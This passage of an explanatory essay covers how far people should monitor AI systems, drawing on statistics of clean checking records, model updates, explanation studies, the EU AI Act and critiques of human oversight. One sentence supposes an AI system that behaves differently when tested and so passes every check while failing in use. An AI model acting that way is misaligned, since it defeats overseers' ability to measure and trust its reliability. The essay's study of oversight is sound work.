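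Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. It is unclear from the trial whether it came from the general accuracy figure or the ratings of individual cases, but the ratings seem more likely to have helped because they indicated where to look. The ratings also have to be right. Other models may spot an error a researcher planted more easily than one they would have made themselves, and a green light on a wrong answer could make a physician less careful than if there were no rating.

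The way an AI explains its answer can also affect how easily people notice its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the image, but a list of several plausible answers gives them little to check.

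The 1993 flight simulation suggests reducing complacency by giving people fewer competing tasks, since participants who only had to monitor did it well. It also suggests making the system less predictable. A hospital could do this without making its AI worse by adding old scans with deliberately wrong labels to the ones Bob rereads. If 1 per cent of 1,000 labels were wrong, adding 100 planted errors would raise the share of wrong labels to 10 per cent. Bob would have a tenth more scans to read, and the hospital would learn how many errors he catches. It would have to remove the planted scans before anyone acted on them.

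When an AI produces more code than people can review, one recommendation is that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Reviewers can then spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm, instead of reading a little of everything.

*The oversight paradox* proposes that people keep their skills from fading by regularly working without AI, as pilots do by flying without the autopilot. This is plausible, but the article reports no trial of it, and patients could get worse care if their physicians practised with the AI off. Bob could instead practise on old X-rays with known diagnoses, and his results would show whether he can still read them well enough to correct the classifier.

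## What gives a user good reason to monitor less?

People often start checking a system less because it has done well so far, and that can be a good reason. But someone who checks badly will also find few errors, so a clean record depends partly on how well the person checked.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the programmer has read 300 of her agent's changes and found no faults. If the agent got 1 change in 100 wrong, the chance of 300 sound changes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She can therefore put its error rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit after n checks with no faults is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

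*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical research, gives this rule for trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for one. How thoroughly the programmer reads matters in the same way. If she notices only half the faults, an agent that errs 2 per cent of the time will look to her like one that errs 1 per cent of the time, so 300 clean checks put the limit at about 2 per cent instead of 1. In general, the limit is 3 divided by the product of n and the share of errors she catches.

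Whether that limit is low enough depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example of the checkout page, the programmer caught 70 per cent of faults, and reading a change was worthwhile only if more than about 1.4 per cent of changes were faulty. After 300 clean checks, her limit would be 3/(300 × 0.7), which is also about 1.4 per cent, so she would have just enough evidence to stop reading those changes. Changes that could leak card details were worth reading even if only one in 6,000 was faulty. To rule out that rate, she would need about 18,000 clean checks if she caught every fault, or 26,000 if she still caught only 70 per cent, and few users will ever have a record that long.

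The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If she reads ten files from each of 30 tasks, and the agent tends to get a whole task right or wrong, she has closer to 30 independent checks than 300, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

When an imperfect checker does find errors, users can correct the count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

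true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose an automated checker flags 3 per cent of outputs, catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound outputs. The true error rate is then (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01), or about 4 per cent. This calculation requires someone to measure how well the checker performs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a calibration set, a sample of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known.

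The correction does not help with a checker that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found this with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one set of tests, an automated gate passed all 100 conversations. By the rule of three, no more than about 3 per cent of conversations should have had problems, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke one of a few fixed rules, so it could have passed thousands more without providing evidence about the other defects.

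An AI judge also read the conversations. In a set of 220, it noted suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. In one test, a customer realised halfway through an order that they were allergic to dairy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent had to check whether anything already in the cart contained dairy. The judge had no category for safety and filed the case under "brand voice".

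### When past checks stop applying

Even a careful check provides evidence only about similar work. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a test or track record supports trust only if its cases match those the user will meet later. They give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples like its training data but poorly on samples with unusual features.

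Suppose Bob has reread 300 scans, 15 of them children's, and found no wrong labels. His upper limit on the error rate is 1 per cent for scans in general, but about 18 per cent for children's scans. If the hospital opens a children's ward, he has little reason to check its scans less. A new hospital can matter as much as a new kind of patient. Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

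Updates can also make old checks out of date, even when the new version is better on average. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured negative flips in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements. At that rate, an update would introduce about 20 errors into 300 previously correct outputs. But going back to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8 per cent of Llama 3.1's correct judgements, which implies that Llama 3.1 made about 19 per cent more correct judgements overall.

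*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicts which answers an update will make worse. Users may not even know that a model has been updated. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers sometimes replace a model without changing the address that customers' software uses to reach it, and they rarely disclose what got worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on a fixed version where the provider offers one and rerunning a set of tests after every update, however minor. The programmer could keep 50 old tasks as tests. Even if the new version passes them all, its error rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 6 per cent, so she would need to read more of its new work for a while.

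A record can also mislead because of how the user chose what to check. If the programmer reads mostly short changes because they take less time, 300 clean checks are weak evidence about the long ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this problem for AI models that label rule-breaking content on a platform. If the most-viewed posts are also the hardest to label, a sample chosen for convenience will give the wrong error rate. Choosing items at random with known probabilities, and weighting each one by the inverse of its probability, corrects this. If the programmer reads half of all changes to the payment code and one in twenty of the rest, she should count each payment change as two and each of the others as twenty.

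She also has to count the failures. Suppose she decides to stop checking after 300 clean results in a row, restarting the count whenever she finds a fault. An agent that errs 1 per cent of the time will eventually pass this test, after about 1,900 tasks on average. By then she will have seen about 19 faults, and if she looks only at the last 300 results, she will overestimate the agent's reliability.

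Finally, a system that behaves differently when it is being tested can pass every check and still fail in ordinary use.

### Without checks, the evidence stops growing

If the programmer stops reading changes after the 300th, her record of checked changes stays at 300 however long she uses the agent. Another 1,000 changes without trouble add evidence only to the extent that she would have heard about a fault. If one fault in ten leads to a customer complaint, 1,000 changes without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 perfect checks. They provide no evidence about faults that nobody would notice, such as a slow leak of customer data.

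Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) suggest in *Adjust for Trust* that users who do not learn the right answers may still change how much they trust an AI, based on their confidence in their own decisions and how they think their expertise compares with the AI's. Their trust could then rise or fall without any new evidence about the system.

Meanwhile, the system may get worse. In a later set of conversations, Zhang and colleagues found some problems that had come back after the developers fixed them. Someone who had checked the fix once and then stopped would have kept believing that it worked. Checking a small random sample would have given them a chance to notice that the problem had returned. A good record is therefore a better reason to reduce checking than to stop it.

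### Justified and warranted trust

Ferrario and Loi propose three conditions for well-founded trust in an AI. The user must justifiably believe that the AI is trustworthy, the AI's trustworthiness must cause that belief, and the belief must cause the user to monitor less.

They take the first condition from Durán and Jongsma, who ask whether physicians can have good reason to believe the results of a "black box", an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. An oncologist cannot trace how it arrived at a dose, but can be justified in believing the result if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma call this view computational reliabilism. They list four indicators that an algorithm is reliable:

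- Verification and validation: developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers test whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a side effect of how they built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- The judgement of experts.

The programmer's 300 checks are closest to the third of these. If she also knows that the developer tested the agent on similar code, she has a better justification than her own record alone provides.

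Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in a result does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction without rechecking it, but they would still have to decide what to do.

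The second condition comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They describe a user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface. Well-funded companies tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so the interface may well be a sign of quality. But if the company made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before, so this trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

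A belief can meet one condition without the other. Suppose Bob reads a sound report on a classifier's accuracy, but the hospital has installed a different version that happens to be just as good. His belief that the classifier is accurate is justified and true, but he would have believed the same if the installed version had been poor. Ferrario and Loi describe the reverse case, in which a physician stops validating an AI's outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. The quality of that data affects how well the AI works, so the physician's trust has some connection to the AI's trustworthiness. But the statistics do not show how often the AI is right, so they do not justify stopping the checks.

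Meeting both conditions still does not settle how much to check. Ferrario and Loi point out that a causal link to trustworthiness does not justify any particular level of trust. For example, Bob's confidence might rise and fall with the classifier's accuracy but always be ten percentage points too high.

The third condition excludes people who check less for some other reason, such as physicians who have no time to check.

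Taken strictly, the second condition also makes it hard to justify giving up monitoring permanently. When Bob stops checking, his belief may still result from how good the classifier was last year. If it gets worse and he has no other way to find out, his trust will stay the same, like that of the user with the attractive interface. To keep his trust warranted, he needs a continuing source of evidence, which could be a colleague's audits or patients' later test results instead of his own rereading.

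### Which of the four physicians should check less?

Ferrario and Loi apply their standard to the four physicians mentioned earlier, two who check a medical AI very little and two who check it a lot.

The trained physician knows the AI and its patterns of error well. If that is why she checks so little, she meets the standard. But her reasons apply to the version she knows, so after an update she should check more until she has seen how the new version behaves.

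The naive physician behaves in the same way, but because the interface is easy to use or colleagues have praised the AI. Jacovi and colleagues accept that expert opinion can give non-experts good reason to trust an AI. But the physician's colleagues give him good reason only if they would have stopped praising the AI had it started making more mistakes. If they had only tried it briefly, they probably would not have noticed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) states that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. This would be true of the naive physician if his AI happened to be excellent, because he would have checked a bad one just as little.

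The critical physician believes that the AI does what its developers promise, but only if a skilled physician catches the obvious errors. Ferrario and Loi say that he has reflective trust (the belief that the AI is trustworthy) but is unwilling to leave it unmonitored. The label is odd, because he believes that the AI needs supervision. He has no reason to check less until he learns something new, such as that the errors occur mainly in one type of case.

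The sceptical physician is new to the job and has no evidence about the AI yet. She is right to trust it very little, and Ferrario and Loi suggest that her near-zero trust could count as an extreme case of justified and warranted trust. Her checks protect today's patients and give her evidence about the AI. After a few hundred checks, she might have as good a reason as the trained physician to check less.

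### Do explanations justify less checking?

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations give users good reason to monitor an AI less, though many developers and researchers hope that explanations will make people trust AI. An explanation might, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction or set out the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

They argue, first, that an explanation is not evidence of reliability. It may show what led to a particular output, but tests show how often the outputs are right. A classifier could highlight the right patch of lung and still misidentify it. They see no justification for checking a well-explained model less than an unexplained one if the explained model has passed tests on a few small datasets and the unexplained one has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Explanations can help developers find and fix faults, but users'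 reason to trust the improved model is its test performance, whether or not explanations helped improve it.

Their second argument is that using an explanation is a form of monitoring. The dermatologist who overruled an AI because the highlighted areas were far from the lesion was checking its answer more closely.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that the program that produces a heat map or a simplified decision tree can be as opaque as the algorithm it is supposed to explain. A physician who trusts the heat map without question has therefore only moved that trust from the algorithm to another program.

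*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanations help only if decision-makers examine them critically, while trust, as Nguyen describes it, is unquestioning. Someone asked both to examine a system's explanations and to trust the system would need incompatible attitudes towards it, so the paper suggests that organisations might give the two tasks to different people. Atf and Lewis describe the same tension in slightly weaker terms, saying that full trust means not constantly doubting the AI.

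That weaker wording allows for a physician who studies the AI's explanations for a month, learns where it goes wrong, and then accepts its answers in the cases it handles well. She avoids the conflict because she deliberates and trusts at different times or about different cases. Someone who is supposed to examine every explanation while feeling no need to do so still faces it.

The best reply to Ferrario and Loi is that explanations can help users focus their checks where errors are likely. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that gives one of two labels and is right only half the time. An explanation shows that it is more likely to be right about some kinds of case than others. If it were right 90 per cent of the time on half the cases and 10 per cent on the rest, a user who could tell the two groups apart could accept the labels in the first, reverse those in the second, and be right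 90 per cent of the time.

A less extreme pattern could still save Bob a lot of work. Suppose his classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 scans, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 scans that show a pacemaker. If an explanation reveals that the classifier reacts to pacemakers, he can reread those 100 scans and could catch 40 errors, compared with an expected five in a random 100. He would still need to compare the labels with correct diagnoses to confirm the pattern, because the explanation might be misleading. He would also need to check a few of the other scans in case the pattern changed.

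Ferrario and Loi could answer that the classifier is no more reliable than before, and that only the combination of the classifier and its user has improved. That is true, but the improvement still gives Bob good reason to check less overall. They also claim that explanations can increase a user's trust in future interactions only if the explanations have led developers to make the AI more reliable. The pacemaker example suggests that this is too strict, because Bob can learn which labels he doesn't need to check while the AI stays the same.

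Explanations can also be more useful when combined with what the user already knows. An article from Harvard describes an experiment about a person whom an AI had labelled high-risk. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a gap in the person's employment had led to the label. They then learned that the person had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. Someone can conclude that the label is wrong only if they know both that the gap led to it and that the gap was harmless.

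Explanations might also make each check quicker. If a coding agent says which test shows that its fix works, the programmer can run that test instead of reading the whole change. She may then check more changes in less time, so whether she monitors less depends on whether we measure monitoring by the number of checks or by the time spent.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested whether it helps to vary explanations according to how much a person trusts an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason had members of the public answer science questions and medical doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

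Doctors' trust in the AI affected how well they used its advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried giving participants reasons to reconsider. When someone's trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested the two separately, with 30 people in each group for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

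| When participants and the AI first disagreed | Supporting explanations, at low trust | Counter-explanations, at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error targeted | Rejecting correct advice: down 13–31% | Accepting wrong advice: down 10–23% |
| Both kinds of error combined | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations even made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

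In most of these experiments, the researchers simulated the AI and controlled its accuracy. They also ran a version of the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. Adjusting the explanations led people to reject less of the correct advice when their trust was low (44 per cent, down from 65) and accept less of the wrong advice when their trust was high (42 per cent, down from 56). Accuracy across these low-trust and high-trust moments rose from 58 to 68 per cent.

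The explanations may not have caused all of the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so they also had more time to think. In a separate test, a ten-second wait with no new information reduced acceptance of wrong advice among people with high trust. The main comparisons also cover only moments when people reported low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed which people did so. For instance, if supporting explanations raised trust among the people who were easiest to convince, those still reporting low trust would be more sceptical than the people they were compared with.

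These results do not show that explanations justify less monitoring. Srinivasan and Thomason measured people's decisions, not their checking of the AI, and the counter-explanations worked by giving trusting people a reason to look again. This fits Ferrario and Loi's view that explanations help when people examine the AI's answers more closely.

Using the method outside the laboratory would also require knowing how much each user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict this from earlier answers and results, but their predictions identified moments of high or low trust poorly. Their rule also did not account for whether the trust was deserved. The simulated AI was right 64 or 71 per cent of the time, and the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time without it, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was hard to justify. The same rating might be reasonable for an AI far more accurate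 than its users, and asking them to reconsider every answer could then waste their time or lead them to reject good advice.

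## Does human oversight give the public reason to trust an AI?

Bob's patients never see the classifier and don't know how often it is wrong. They can't check their scans themselves, and few will learn how long Bob looked at a scan before he agreed with its label. People who apply for a job or a loan are in the same position when a company uses AI to rank them. Organisations often try to reassure patients and applicants by promising that a person oversees the system. Whether this gives them a reason to trust the outcome depends on what the overseer does and whether anybody would notice if the overseer stopped.

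### Trusting an AI and its user together

Ferrario and Loi suggest treating the AI and its user as a unit, the AI-user dyad. The patient is now the trustor, and Bob is part of what the patient trusts. The dyad is reliable if the diagnoses Bob makes with the classifier's help are accurate enough to meet the standards of the public and its institutions. Two hospitals could buy the same classifier and get very different results because physicians at one read the scans more carefully.

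Ferrario and Loi describe an apparent paradox in which the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI fully. A physician who accepts every label passes on every error, while one who doubts the incorrect labels can correct some of them. The patient can trust the diagnosis because the physician does not completely trust the classifier. These attitudes are consistent because the patient is trusting the dyad, while the physician is deciding how far to trust the classifier alone.

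A physician's doubts about a classifier's labels help patients only if they are selective. Suppose the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 scans and the physician corrects 40 of them. Wrongly overruling 40 of the 950 correct labels, about 4 per cent, would cancel out the benefit. In a signal detection model with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, he would question 42 of the wrong labels and 151 of the right ones. If he reversed every label he questioned, 159 scans would end up mislabelled, about three times as many as with the classifier alone. The criterion that minimizes mistakes would leave about 40. Patients need a physician who can tell right labels from wrong ones, and a more suspicious physician is not necessarily better at this.

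Ferrario and Loi think explanations could help physicians choose which outputs to doubt. They also suggest that patients could treat explainability as a rough sign of how reliable a physician and an AI are together, because direct evidence is scarce. Developers can test an AI on thousands of old cases, but it is harder to get data on how well a particular physician uses it, and a hospital is unlikely to publish figures that could stigmatise its staff.

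This is a weak sign, because Bob may not open the explanation tool or understand it. A hospital could give patients better evidence by publishing a department's overall diagnostic accuracy, which would not single anyone out.

The public may also be worried about how an AI is used rather than how accurate it is. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that people can be right to distrust a well-designed system if the social context suggests that someone is using it against their interests. For example, an insurer's AI and the clerk who uses it might be very good at predicting which customers will give up after a first refusal. Customers would have no reason to trust the pair, however carefully the clerk checked the predictions.

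### Does the dyad answer Zanotti's objection?

In his 2025 paper *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, the philosopher Giacomo Zanotti argues that developers and policymakers should make AI trustworthy without trying to make people trust it. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, he gives three reasons. First, people's trust depends on many influences that have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. Second, some common ways of increasing trust, such as giving a system human-like features, are ethically questionable because they partly deceive users. Third, trust can lead people to rely on a system without monitoring it, even when its risks are serious and largely unknown. Promoting trust can therefore undermine the continuous monitoring that trustworthy AI requires.

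In an earlier paper, *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues argued that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful because it covers fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy as well as accuracy. They wanted constant assessment of systems that developers can't make transparent, and they questioned whether the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. The paper is compatible with Zanotti's later argument, because developers can aim to deserve trust without encouraging it. The later argument requires only that people who trust a system tend to monitor it less, not that trust be defined as the absence of monitoring. The studies of drivers found this tendency, but the survey of chatbot users did not.

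Distinguishing patients' trust from physicians' trust answers part of the objection. Patients can trust the diagnosis while physicians keep checking the classifier, so public trust does not have to reduce the monitoring that makes that trust reasonable. Zanotti's warning then applies mainly to what a hospital tells its physicians.

The two audiences overlap. A hospital that advertises the accuracy of its AI to patients is also advertising it to Bob, who may then look less closely. It could reduce this risk by telling patients about the checking instead, such as how many labels physicians corrected last year. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is both the user and the person at risk, with no separate user to check the answer, so any trust that makes them check less reduces their own protection.

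The same conflict can arise among the people who rely on Bob. If patients, managers and regulators all trust him and his classifier, his checks could lapse without anyone noticing. Patients would recognise few of his mistakes, so they lose little by not monitoring him, but somebody else has to monitor him. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions could audit dyads like Bob and his classifier, and ask whether such controls would be compatible with a high level of public trust. They cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in the 2002 Reith Lectures that institutions can damage public trust by tightening controls to restore it.

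An audit won't necessarily have that effect on patients. Bob might take it as a sign of distrust, but for a patient who has never met him, it may be the only evidence of how well he works. The dyad therefore removes the contradiction between public trust and monitoring, as long as someone keeps monitoring the user.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides this work between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include AI in certain products that need independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

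Bob's classifier would probably be high-risk, with the hospital as its deployer. The programmer's coding agent usually would not be high-risk, so these rules would not require anyone to oversee it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its outputs and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system according to the provider's instructions; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
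| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still complies with the Act |

Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. The provider must build some oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, and can specify others for the deployer to carry out. These measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere if this would increase the risks or make the system perform worse, but the final article leaves out that condition. A hospital could therefore give Bob every power the article lists, and Bob and the classifier together could still be less accurate than the classifier alone.

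Article 26 also requires the hospital, as deployer, to tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the classifier as instructed puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Fines for breaching deployers' duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The effect of these fines depends on whether anyone detects the breach.

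Monitoring under Article 72 can reveal problems that no single hospital would find. If a classifier misses a rare infection that each hospital sees twice a year, a provider with data from 50 hospitals could examine 100 cases a year. But the provider depends partly on the hospitals for that data, and physicians can't report errors they don't notice.

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two qualified people must separately verify it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check helps less if both people tend to misjudge the same blurred faces.

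Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers the chapter containing Articles 14 and 26. Article 72 is in another chapter but has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Bob's classifier could therefore remain outside these rules for years.

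The Act will also require deployers, for most of the listed purposes, to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. People will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. An applicant who knows that an AI ranked her can at least ask what the human reviewer did with the ranking.

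Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent. EU data protection authorities say in guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision unread. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when a person at the lender formally makes the final decision.

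### Do overseers correct harmful or discriminatory outputs?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green doubts that these requirements protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people can't do. Green concludes that such policies can make matters worse. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person has the final word. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer.

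Some of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Participants recruited online estimated the risk that criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk scores still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. They also used the scores differently depending on the defendant's race, leading to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were not judges and worked only from short descriptions, so they may have done worse than a court would.

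For a study at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals with relevant experience in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one the researchers had designed to be fair. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair AI, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

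One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single recommendation. Suppose an AI rejects 30 per cent of qualified women and 20 per cent of equally qualified men. A recruiter who examines one woman's rejection may find a plausible reason for it, because most of the women the AI rejects would have been rejected at the men's rate too. Someone would have to compare about 290 women with 290 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Overseers who approve decisions one by one cannot easily make this comparison, even if they are alert and impartial, but a company that tracks outcomes over time could make it routinely.

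Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have done better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate using an algorithm that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

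Workers in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. Cheng and colleagues report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were selected for investigation. With the workers' decisions, the disparity was 9 per cent. A smaller disparity does not prove that the workers chose the right cases, and the algorithm was never meant to decide alone. Still, the two studies are good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all.

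The workers had advantages that many overseers lack. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they could notice if a wrong score conflicted with other evidence. They also had experience of similar cases. Participants who see only a short profile and a score have much less to help them catch an error. Together, the results suggest that oversight can work where people have independent information and the authority to use it, but that policymakers should not assume it will work wherever they require it.

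Another reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A person who makes the decision can hear an applicant's objection, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. These benefits are good reasons to involve people, but they do not make the decisions more accurate, and an overseer who routinely approves the machine's output without thinking provides few of them.

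Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. For Allegheny County, the evidence about oversight might include studies like the two just described. For a new system, it would have to come from trials, which would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones.

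### Promising a human can raise trust on its own

People seem more accepting of AI when they are promised human oversight. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were reluctant to use medical AI partly because they thought it would neglect what was unique about them. This reluctance disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing the provider. In Naomi Aoki's 2021 online experiment on using AI to plan nursing care in Japan, people's initial trust was higher when they were told that humans remained in the decision loop.

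Participants in such experiments respond to a description and can't observe whether the physician or care manager would catch a mistake, so the promise of oversight alone must account for the increase in trust. The quality of oversight might still matter to people who knew about it. If a hospital told patients that its physicians corrected two errors in ten, they might well trust it less than one whose physicians corrected eight. But patients rarely get this information, and the AI Act does not require hospitals to publish it.

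A company can therefore gain public trust by appointing an overseer who has no time to check the AI's work. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, this trust is unwarranted, because patients would trust the AI and its overseer just as much if the checking were worthless. Patients who want a better reason for trust could ask what share of the AI's errors the overseers catch, and who measured it.

Policymakers can also direct attention to the wrong party to trust. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, notes that in privacy law and the governance of online platforms, trust has concerned organisations with clear legal identities. Discussions of "trustworthy AI" instead concern trust in the system itself, and critics object that this diverts responsibility from the people behind it. A patient harmed by a classifier's wrong label cannot sue the classifier but may have a claim against the hospital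 or the company that sold it, so it matters to her whether they can be held to their promises.

### Building distrust into institutions

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of Green's criticism but thinks that better institutions could make human oversight effective. Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they can influence a decision before it is made. Bob is a first-degree overseer because his judgement can change the diagnosis. An auditor who reads the hospital's logs in December is a second-degree overseer because she can only correct decisions afterwards. Either may lack the competence to find errors or have incentives not to look for them. Bob might not know how to read an unusual scan, or might be under pressure to finish forty by noon. An auditor might not understand the classifier, or might avoid looking for errors because she hopes the hospital will hire her again.

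Laux's solution comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a "paradox of democracy", in which citizens can trust a government partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may not deserve trust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office protect people from incompetent or corrupt officials. Laux proposes treating the overseers of AI the same way and derives six principles. The examples show how a hospital might apply them.

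- **Justification:** the hospital has to give reasons for its arrangements, such as why one physician's reading is enough for a given type of scan.
- **Periodical mandates:** overseers serve for a limited time, so that a physician who has grown used to agreeing with the classifier is eventually replaced or reassessed.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide difficult cases together.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body controls everything, so the department that bought the classifier does not also judge whether it works.
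- **Justiciability and accountability:** patients can challenge a decision before an independent body, and overseers answer for failing to do their job.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how the oversight works and what it finds.

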